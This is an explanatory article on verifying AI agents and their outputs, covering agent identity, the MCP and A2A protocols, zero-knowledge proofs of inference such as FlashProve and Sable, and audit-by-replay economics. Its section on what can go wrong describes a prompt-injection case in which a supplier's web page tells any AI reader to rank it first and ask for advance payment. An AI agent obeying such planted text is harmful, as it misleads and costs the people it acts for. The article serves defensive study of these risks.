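# Verifying AI agents and their outputs: cryptographic proof, secure hardware, identity and coordination

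## What has to be trusted when AI agents deal with each other

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by sending messages, running code or making payments, with limited supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Its provider is the company that runs the underlying model and returns the model's answers. Agents now buy, hire and report on behalf of people, and they often deal with agents that belong to strangers. Verification here means giving one party evidence about another party's agent that it can check for itself: whose agent it is, what it may do, what software it runs on and whether its work is sound. The methods come from cryptography, secure hardware, research on fault-tolerant computer networks and ordinary commercial practice.

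Consider a twelve-person workshop that builds bicycle trailers and has run short of wheel bearings. Its purchasing agent finds a research agent that a stranger operates, pays a few euros for a report on bearing suppliers, reads the report, and orders 400 bearings for €1,800 from the supplier at the top of the ranking. Nobody at the workshop looks at any of this until a parcel arrives. Whether the purchase was sensible depends on five questions:

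- Who runs the research agent, and so who answers for a bad report?
- What may each agent do? The workshop might let its purchasing agent spend up to €2,000 on parts, for instance, but not sign a yearly contract.
- Which model and which program produced the report?
- Is the report right? The supplier has to exist, and has to sell bearings of that size at that price.
- What happens if some of the participants fail or lie?

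Settling one of these does not settle the others. A reputable firm can run the research agent under its own name and still send a report with the wrong bearing size, and a correct report can come from a cheaper model than the one the workshop paid for.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly separate four things that "identity" can refer to: the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration of that model, with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running process on one machine) and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. They argue that confusing these leads to mismatched solutions. A workload credential proves that the other party is a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next, partly because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

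*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that one agent identity bind together the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority to spend, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This is a reasonable design for a record that buyers look up, though each entry still needs its own kind of evidence. A buyer can check a company name against a public register, but no such register shows which model an agent was running at a given time. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also proposes evaluating agent networks on several separate dimensions, including payment and accountability, and reporting the results as a profile instead of a single trust score.

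### Five tools from cryptography

Evidence on any of these questions travels as data between machines whose owners have no reason to trust each other. Five standard tools let the receiver detect tampering.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always yields 32 bytes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A workshop that keeps the 32-byte hash of a supplier report can therefore check years later whether a copy of the report is identical to the original.

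A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose a bearing supplier wants to bid €4.50 apiece without showing rivals the price. It picks a long random number, hashes the number together with the price, and publishes the hash. After the deadline it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without the random number, a rival could hash all ten thousand prices from €0.01 to €100.00 and find the match. A provider can commit to a model's weights in much the same way, and if it later swaps in other weights, they won't match the commitment.

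A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that lets someone check one item in a large set against a single short value, the root. Take a report of eight pages. The author hashes each page to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, hashes neighbouring pairs together to get $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$, hashes those in pairs to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and hashes that last pair to get the root. A buyer who holds only the root and receives page 3 needs three more values, the sibling hashes $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The check then runs upwards (the sign ‖ means "joined end to end"):

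$$h_3 = H(\text{page 3}), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 ‖ h_4), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} ‖ h_{34}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} ‖ h_{5678})$$

If the final value equals the root, page 3 belongs to the report. The three sibling hashes take up 96 bytes. The number of siblings grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves, so a tree with about a million leaves needs 20, or 640 bytes. This small proof size makes the structure useful for model weights and for long records of what agents did.

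A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the research agent's operator signs the report and a machine along the way changes a price from €4.50 to €5.40, the check fails. The signature doesn't show that €4.50 was the true price or that a message is new. A signed order for 400 bearings passes the check every time it is sent, so a careful seller requires an order number inside the signed text and accepts each number only once.

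A certificate chain connects a public key, which is only a number, to a name. Suppose issuer R signs the statement "this key belongs to issuer B", B signs "this key belongs to research.example", and research.example signs the report. The workshop's software already holds R's key, so it can check the three signatures in order and trace the report to research.example. R is the root of trust, meaning that the whole chain depends on R and nothing in the chain checks R. Anyone who steals R's private key can produce a false chain in which every signature is valid.

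### How agents connect today

The purchase needs two kinds of connection, and an open protocol exists for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) links it to other agents. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. A2A moved there in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. An application called the host connects to servers, and each server offers data, message templates or tools that the model can call. In the workshop, one server might expose the stock database and another the ordering system. The current version is dated 2026-07-28, and the maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that the July version removed sessions from the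 protocol. Each request now includes the version and capability details that a server needs, so the server can handle it without a record of earlier ones. Under the specification, a host must obtain the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool, and should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The maintainers acknowledge in the specification that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application is responsible for doing so.

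Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable specification, version 1.0, came out in March 2026. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 a release candidate. To get the report on bearing suppliers, the purchasing agent would first fetch the research agent's "agent card", a structured description that by default sits at a fixed address on the operator's web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses at which to call it and the ways in which a caller must authenticate. The purchasing agent then sends a message asking for the report. The research agent opens a task, which moves through defined states and may pause in the state "input required" while the agent asks for the diameter of the axle. When the task is complete, the research agent returns the report as an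 "artifact", A2A's term for an output.

The caller sees only what the research agent chooses to return and, as Rijo notes, none of its reasoning, memory or tools. The protocol doesn't cover anything the agent calls inside its own process. So A2A can deliver a report, but a completed task is no evidence about the model that produced the report or whether its contents are true. Otsuka and colleagues find that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, and that identity is outside MCP's scope by design. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) matches MCP to the question "What can an agent do?" and A2A to "Which agent handles this task?", neither of which covers whether to believe the result.

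Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". To check a card, the client puts it into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. It then verifies the signature over those bytes with the key that the signature names. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key and name that key, so the client needs some independent reason, such as a certificate chain, to connect the key with the operator. Signing is also optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on the server's signing and the client's checking separately, according to the documentation page *Card Signing*.

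### What can go wrong

Model substitution means serving a different, cheaper or altered model than the one promised. The research agent's operator may do it, or may itself be the victim, since many operators buy model access through resellers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, point out that a customer of such an intermediary cannot verify what is actually running without some additional mechanism. They also give a definition of honest service. Let $M^*$ be the model in the contract, $S$ whatever really handles the requests, and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of requests. Service integrity requires that

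$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

The left-hand condition keeps the distance $D$ between the distribution of answers the customer gets and the distribution the promised model would give within a tolerance $\epsilon$. The right-hand condition requires the charge $c$ to equal the published price $\pi$ for the request's actual usage $\tau_S(x)$. The definition compares distributions, so a single reply can seldom expose a swapped model, because the promised model might sometimes write the same bearing report.

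Researchers have given this failure little attention. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of the security of hosted models and found that 44.2% concerned whether the model behaves as its policy requires, while service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%. The true imbalance is probably larger, since they included only representative studies of model behaviour but tried to collect everything on service integrity. They also found that a customer cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's cooperation.

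Impersonation is easiest at the start of an exchange, because the purchasing agent reads the agent card before it has any reason to trust the other side. According to AG2, a substituted card can direct calls to another host, drop a requirement to authenticate, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. Later in the exchange, messages can be altered. Encryption protects a message between two machines, but a relay that decrypts and forwards it can change the price or the supplier's bank account. A signature by the original sender lets the receiver detect the change, provided the receiver has the right key.

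Signatures don't detect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. A supplier could hide a line on its web page telling any AI reader to rank it first and to recommend payment in advance. If the research agent complies, its report will still carry a valid signature. The planted text may also survive into the report and reach the purchasing agent, which has the power to pay. Zhou and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models take in the developer's instructions, the user's request and third-party content as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces the boundaries between them.

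Errors can also spread without any attacker. The research agent misreads a price per box of ten as a price per bearing, the purchasing agent orders 400 boxes, and a bookkeeping agent moves money to cover the bill. Apart from the one misreading, each agent did its job correctly on the data it received. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists cascading failures of this kind among the weaknesses that aligning individual agents cannot address, and argues for designing trust into agent networks from the start. It is a vision paper and does not measure how often such networks fail. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for knowledge in general. People already depend on the testimony of experts they cannot check, and they may soon depend on agents that depend on other agents.

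### Seven views of what trust should rest on

Engineers and researchers disagree about where the workshop should look for its assurance.

- Mathematical proof: the provider attaches a cryptographic proof that the stated model produced the stated answer, possibly a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement.
- Re-running the model: someone else repeats the computation, or a sample of it, and compares the results.
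- Secure hardware: the processor itself signs a statement, known as an attestation, about which program it has loaded.
- Identity and permission: the agent shows who stands behind it and presents a mandate, a signed record of what that person has allowed it to do.
- Agreement among agents: several agents do the work and vote, under rules that tolerate some Byzantine members, meaning members that may fail in any way, including lying differently to different partners.
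- Checking the result: the workshop ignores how the report came about and tests the report, for example by asking the supplier for a quote.
- Records and recourse: the parties keep tamper-evident logs, limit what any agent can lose, and settle on who pays when something goes wrong.

These can be combined. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where independent validators can post checks based on secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs or re-execution backed by a financial stake. But advocates of the different views disagree about whether an agent that passes every check of its identity and software will also behave well. They also disagree about who should control agents' identities, how much those identities should reveal about the people behind them, what the checking costs, and whether anyone would pay for it on an €1,800 order of bearings.

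## Proving mathematically which model produced an answer

Suppose the bearing report was bad, and a year later the workshop and the research agent's operator disagree about whether the promised model wrote it. The operator may hold a signed receipt from its provider, but Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a receipt comes from the party suspected of cheating. Re-running the model requires the weights, and usually the random seed and any hidden instructions, which customers of a closed model don't have. An attestation from secure hardware requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware instead. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, argues that only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that depends only on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check at any later time without the weights.

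The provider first publishes a commitment $C_W$ to the model's weights $W$. It then sends each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a proof that the committed model, given $x$, produces $y$. The verifier runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment, prompt and answer, and accepts or rejects it. A usable system must be complete, meaning that an honest provider's proofs pass, and sound, meaning that nobody can get a false claim accepted except with negligible probability. A zero-knowledge proof also lets the provider keep its weights secret, but soundness doesn't require this property.

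If a model has public weights, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it belongs to the named model. For a closed model, the commitment only ties answers to each other and to any tests run under the same commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how an auditor could still use this to tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version for which their results no longer hold. Anthropic also hopes that such proofs will help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to a company post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

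### Turning a model into equations

A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, with a few non-linear steps in between. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) − 1000 as 0, but (1000 − 1000) + 4 as 4. Solberg notes that results vary with the GPU program, the batch of requests and the order of summation, and that one changed token alters every token after it. This is a problem for a proof, which needs a single correct answer.

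The usual solution is to replace the model with an exact integer function. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, with a power of two as the scale for each column. The values that pass from layer to layer are 24-bit integers. Multiplications and additions are exact, and rounding happens only at fixed places under a fixed rule. To divide an integer $a$ by $2^k$ and round to the nearest integer $c$, the provider also supplies a remainder $u$ such that

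$$a + 2^{k-1} = 2^k c + u, \qquad 0 \le u < 2^k.$$

With $a = 1005$ and $k = 4$, this gives 1005 + 8 = 1013 = 16 × 63 + 5, so $c = 63$. Without the condition on $u$, the provider could claim $c = 60$ and $u = 53$, since 16 × 60 + 53 is also 1013.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number $p$, so values wrap around at $p$ like hours on a clock. Sable uses $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, about 2.13 billion, because numbers below it fit into one machine word and GPUs handle them quickly. The wrap-around could let a provider cheat, for instance by passing off 10 as 3 when working modulo 7. Solberg therefore sets bounds that keep both sides of every equation below $p$. A sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers, for example, stays below $2^{29}$. Earlier systems such as zkLLM used primes so large that no intermediate value could reach them, but this makes the arithmetic much slower.

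### Checking a sum without adding it up

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, so a customer who checked the result by repeating them would save little work over running the model. Each number in the result is a sum of many smaller products, and the sumcheck protocol lets someone check a claimed sum over a huge number of terms in a few short steps.

The provider might claim to know the sum of the polynomial $g(x,y) = 2x + 3y + xy$ over all four combinations of 0 and 1 for $x$ and $y$. The true sum is $g(0,0) + g(1,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,1) = 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11$.

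1. The provider claims 11 and sends a polynomial in $x$ alone, in which it has already summed over $y$: $s_1(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 5x + 3$. The customer checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 3 + 8 = 11$.
2. The customer picks a random number, say 4, and computes $s_1(4) = 23$. The provider now has to show that $g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 23$.
3. The provider sends $s_2(y) = g(4,y) = 8 + 7y$. The customer checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 8 + 15 = 23$.
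4. The customer picks another random number, say 5, and computes $s_2(5) = 43$. It compares this with $g(4,5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43$, and accepts.

Now suppose the provider claims 12. The honest message $5x + 3$ would fail because its two values add up to 11, so the provider sends a false one, such as $6x + 3$, whose values 3 and 9 add up to 12. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at $x = 0$, so the provider has another false claim to defend unless the customer happens to pick 0. At 4, the false line gives 27 instead of the true value, 23. The provider then needs a second message whose two values add up to 27, such as $8 + 11y$, which gives 63 at 5. But $g(4,5)$ is 43, so the customer rejects the claim.

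The provider can cheat undetected only if one of the random numbers falls on a point where the false line crosses the true one. For a sum over $n$ variables and a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in each, the chance is at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the customer chooses from. In the example, this bound is $2/|\mathbb{F}|$. With only ten values, the provider could succeed up to a fifth of the time. Sable draws these challenges from an extended number system with about $2^{124}$ elements, which lowers the bound to about $2^{-123}$.

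The polynomial $g$ was itself a small table in disguise. It takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6 at the four corners, and no other polynomial of degree at most one in each variable does. A table of any length $2^n$ has a unique polynomial of this type, its multilinear extension. For a matrix product $C = AB$, the provider uses the extensions $\tilde{A}$, $\tilde{B}$ and $\tilde{C}$ and proves at random points $r_x$ and $r_y$ that

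$$\tilde{C}(r_x, r_y) = \sum_{k} \tilde{A}(r_x, k)\,\tilde{B}(k, r_y).$$

For the 4,096-wide matrices, the sum over $k$ takes 12 rounds, since $4096 = 2^{12}$. The last round leaves a claim about one value of $\tilde{A}$ and one of $\tilde{B}$. If $A$ holds the output of the previous layer, the provider proves the value of $\tilde{A}$ in the same way, working backwards from the answer, layer by layer, to the prompt. If $B$ holds weights, the value of $\tilde{B}$ has to agree with the commitment.

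To make this last check possible, Sable encodes each column of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which produces twice as many symbols as there are weights. Any change to a column then changes more than half of its symbols. Sable puts the symbols in a Merkle tree. For each proof, the provider reveals the symbols at 153 random positions, and the customer checks that they are consistent with the claimed value.

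The customer doesn't need to take part in the proof. With the Fiat-Shamir technique, the provider computes each "random" challenge as a hash of all its messages so far. It can't choose a message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. The result is a single file that anyone can check years later. A dishonest provider can still try many messages in private, looking for a hash that lets a false proof pass, so the chance of success per attempt must be tiny. Solberg puts it at $2^{-103}$ for Sable.

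### Tables for the non-linear steps

Some steps, such as the exponential function inside the attention mechanism, have no short equation. For these, the proof system precomputes a public table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which turns a question about membership into one about fractions. Suppose the table holds 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the provider looked up 4, 4 and 9. Then, for every $Z$ at which the fractions exist,

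$$\frac{1}{Z-4} + \frac{1}{Z-4} + \frac{1}{Z-9} = \frac{2}{Z-4} + \frac{1}{Z-9}.$$

The left side has one fraction per lookup. The right side uses the provider's stated count of how often it used each table entry. The customer tests the equation at a random $Z$. If the provider had looked up a 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain $1/(Z-5)$, and no set of counts on the right could match it. Real table entries are pairs or longer tuples, so the protocol first combines each one into a single number using random multipliers.

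Modulo $p$, exactly $p$ lookups of the same wrong value, such as 5, add up to $p/(Z-5) = 0$, so the check misses them. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times $p$, so it splits them into chunks of at most $2^{30}$ lookups, which is less than $p$, and proves each chunk with its own counts.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM in 2024. It combined sumcheck for the matrix products, a lookup method for the non-linear steps and a special protocol for attention, and it could prove an inference in under fifteen minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Progress then looked slow for a while. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* cited zkLLM in describing zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than plain inference and infeasible for large models.

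That description is now out of date. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for verifying a language model's inference from end to end. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. But it labels its benchmarks alpha, and as of 12 August 2026 it had published neither its code nor its proof system, so nobody outside the company could re-run the benchmarks or review the proof system's soundness, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out.

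Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with a post titled *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. The prover processes only those parameters and streams the weights through the GPU in layer-sized pieces, so it can run on a single 80 GB GPU. On one H100, it proves about 110 tokens per second. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, by Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic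 creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof of about 19 MB for each request of 1,024 tokens, the longest text the prototype accepts. Checking takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and needs no GPU. Anthropic compared proving with vLLM, a common program for serving models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the baseline is prompt processing, in which the server reads a text in one pass. Writing a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple should be somewhat lower when measured against the GPU time for a full reply.

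By default, a FlashProve proof covers one generated token, the one that the integer model ranks highest after a given text. That may be the whole answer to a yes-or-no question, but in a three-page bearing report, something else could have written all the text before that token. The software can also check every token of a reply, and Anthropic measured no difference in speed. But ordinary replies don't pass this strict check. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from normal floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

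This is unsurprising because the two kinds of arithmetic often disagree. According to Solberg's account of FlashProve, the integer model's top token differs from that of the 16-bit floating-point model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout if the disagreements were independent. FlashProve therefore offers a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. But a looser rule also makes it easier for a cheaper model that makes nearly the same choices to pass, and Ticong describes its assurance as narrower.

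### What the machine-checked proofs cover

The FlashProve team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean and showed that it accepts only the statements that the soundness theorem covers. A separate C++ program does the checking in daily use. It has agreed with the Lean version on every test proof, but neither it nor the prover has been formally verified. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that its own model, Claude, produced the improvements behind the system, which seems another reason for outsiders to read closely.

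Such a gap between a protocol and its code left a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash. In June 2026 Zcash disclosed that the proof system behind one of its private payment pools was missing an equation, so a dishonest user could have spent the same coin any number of times. Axiom, a company that works on proof systems, notes that the flaw had been there since 2022 despite testing and audits. This doesn't suggest that FlashProve has a similar flaw, but a customer who relies on its C++ program is trusting code that Lean never checked.

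### Proving a whole reply

Sable, which Solberg published in the same month for the company MoonMath.ai, is designed differently. On one GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. This is 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own serving program takes to compute the same tokens.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Test model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 8-bit weights |
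| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Covers | one token by default | every token, the random choices and the stopping point |

The speeds were measured on different GPUs and the overheads against different baselines, so the comparison is only rough. Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes about as long per active parameter and token as Sable does on its dense models, while also providing zero knowledge.

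The two differ more in what they prove. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and FlashProve doesn't check that step. Suppose a model would recommend supplier A in 40% of its replies and supplier B in 60%. A provider that chooses its own "random" numbers could return A every time, and each reply would still be a genuine output of the promised model. Sable prevents this by using a random number from the customer, called the nonce. The seed for all random choices is a hash of the nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the provider can't pick it. For example, three candidate tokens might have integer weights 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10. If the seed yields the fraction 0.72 for this position, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives 7. The first token covers the numbers 0 to 5, the second 6 to 8 and the third 9, so the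 second token is the only valid choice.

Sable also proves that the reply ended where the model ended it. Without this proof, any beginning of a valid reply would also be valid, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short. FlashProve accepts replies that have been cut short as valid. A provider could still refuse requests until it gets a nonce whose outcome it likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt.

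The customer still has to trust a source other than the provider for the commitment and a digest of the tables, because the choice of tables determines the function. The customer also has to see the complete text that the model read. Sable's check therefore fails if the provider puts hidden instructions before the customer's prompt, as many commercial services do. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions and keeps them secret.

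### Is the integer model the right model to prove?

Exact arithmetic makes models somewhat less accurate. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the text that follows (lower is better), is 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to storing parts of the attention mechanism in 8 bits. On two newer Qwen3 models, a better choice of scales closed 53% and 23% of the perplexity gap without adding proving work. Both integer models came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's developers ran no such tests, so it is unclear how much usefulness its integer model loses.

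One reply to the objection is that the provider should serve the integer model. The proof then covers exactly what the customer receives, and the provider reports the loss in accuracy as it would for any compressed model. Solberg takes this position, and it seems reasonable for a customer who needs evidence more than the last few points of quality. However, providers would have to give up the fast floating-point software they already run.

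Song rejects this trade-off and proposes proving the floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance for rounding and only on random samples. The provider records the intermediate values during normal service, and a background program later proves a few blocks that a hash selects. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most $2^{-105}$. A provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts would have only about a $2^{-41}$ chance of passing with such errors. The design uses 105 samples for each of three groups of checks, or 315 in total.

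The weakness is that, under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a group, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every reply and still pass. Song argues that ordinary cheating changes much more than this, since routing a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. The evidence so far is thin. *FlashProve-Next* is an unreviewed preprint by one independent researcher. It reports no false rejections across millions of honestly computed blocks, but its largest full demonstrations are on small models, and Song lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for its newest prover as an open problem.

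### How a proof can leak the weights

Sable's proofs contain actual symbols from the encoded weights, and these add up. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of four symbols from every column of weights, and half of a column's symbols are enough to reconstruct all of it. A column has $2^{22}$ groups, so after $T$ proofs an observer holds an expected fraction

$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of them. This reaches one half at about $T = 19{,}000$. At one proof per second, a patient customer would have the whole model in a little over five hours. For a model whose weights are already public this does no harm, and Solberg recommends Sable only for such models until he adds a zero-knowledge layer. Customers' prompts need care as well, because a proof that covers a batch of requests reveals values from every text in the batch.

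FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Its hidden commitment can also serve only a limited number of requests, at most 688,127 batches of 24, or about 16.5 million, before the provider has to repeat a 39-minute preparation. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate could reveal something about the weights, and Infobae reports that the company left this risk unaddressed in the current version. Holding every proof until a fixed time might prevent this leak, but it would add delay.

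Song describes a leak that no delay would fix. If a provider serves floating-point answers but proves integer ones, the two sometimes disagree, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. Whether they disagree depends on the model's internal values, so each missing proof reveals a little about those values. Song argues that with enough queries, any such refusal rate above zero becomes a usable signal. Sable has a related problem because its integer function is undefined for inputs that push a value out of range, and the prover stops on those inputs. A customer can confirm that the stop was genuine by running the function if the weights are open, but would have to trust the provider if they are closed.

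### Proofs of training

Proofs of inference leave open where the weights came from. A proof of training would start from a commitment to the initial weights $W_0$ and a Merkle root of the training data, and show that a published procedure leads from these to the final weights. In the simplest procedure, each step is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \nabla L(W_t; B_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of data for that step, $L$ measures the model's error on it, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The provider has to prove the forward computation, the backward computation that yields $\nabla L$, the update itself and the presence of $B_t$ in the committed data. During inference one commitment serves many requests, but in training the weights change at every step, so every step needs a new commitment. One way to keep the final proof short is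 recursion, in which each proof also covers the checking of the one before it.

Researchers had published zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks by 2024, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes an efficient version for large language models. A full proof of a frontier training run is still far away. Even for a 32-billion-parameter model, one GPU running at Sable's speed of about 44 tokens per second would take around 7,000 years to prove just the forward computation over 10 trillion tokens of training data. More efficient provers and many thousands of GPUs could shorten this, but proving would still add to the cost of an already expensive run.

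Proving a random sample of the steps takes much less computation than proving all of them. If 1% of the steps were false, 300 random samples would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works well against a developer who trained on a very different dataset or for much longer than it declared, but 300 samples would almost certainly miss a few poisoned batches in a run of a million steps. A narrower proof could show only how much computing power a training run used. That may be enough for a government or treaty body that wants to enforce a limit on training, and the developer wouldn't have to show that every batch was clean.

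## Checking answers by re-running the model

Random sampling also works for inference, without a proof. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money has to do it often for the savings to matter. An auditor who has the promised model's weights can therefore re-run the model for a small random sample of past answers and compare the results. If the provider forfeits a deposit when caught, cheating can cost it money on average even though most answers go unchecked. An order for bearings would then not need a proof of every answer, which costs far more than the answer itself.

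Replaying an answer also takes less computing than generating it, because during generation the GPU has to reload stored intermediate results from memory for every token. An auditor already has the complete reply, so it can feed the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass and get the predictions for every position at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put this pass at 3 to 10 times the speed of generation. At that ratio, replaying 1% of answers adds 0.1% to 0.33% to the computing work. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, claim that each replay takes about 1% as much computing as the original inference. That is hard to reconcile with a speed-up of 3 to 10 times, and most of the team works for Gradient Network, the company behind the design.

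### How much auditing deters a cheat

Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an auditor replays a random 1%. Each request then has a chance of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of being a cheat that the auditor looks at. Over 1,000 requests, the chance that the auditor looks at one or more cheats is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

After 5,000 requests it is above 99%.

The size of the deposit depends on three other numbers. Let $s$ be what the provider saves on each cheated request, $a$ the share of requests that the auditor replays, and $d$ the chance that a replay exposes a cheat. A cheat brings in $s$ and loses the deposit $D$ with probability $ad$, so it doesn't pay if $adD > s$. With a saving of one cent, a 1% audit rate and 95% detection,

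$$D > \frac{0.01}{0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 1.05 \text{ dollars}.$$

The result doesn't depend on how often the provider cheats, because every cheat carries the same gain and the same risk. It assumes that the provider pays for each cheat an auditor finds, or has to stop after the first. If the auditor reports only after 1,000 cheated requests and the provider has only one deposit to lose, the provider has already saved 10 dollars, so the deposit has to be larger than that.

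A very large deposit would cover this, but false alarms make it expensive for honest providers. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest provider audited on ten of 1,000 requests has an almost 10% chance of losing its deposit. The scheme therefore needs either a test with very few false alarms or a second, more exact check before anyone loses a deposit.

### Why an honest replay gives a different answer

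Checking whether the replay produces the same text would accuse honest providers of cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, set to take the most likely token at every step, and got 80 different replies.

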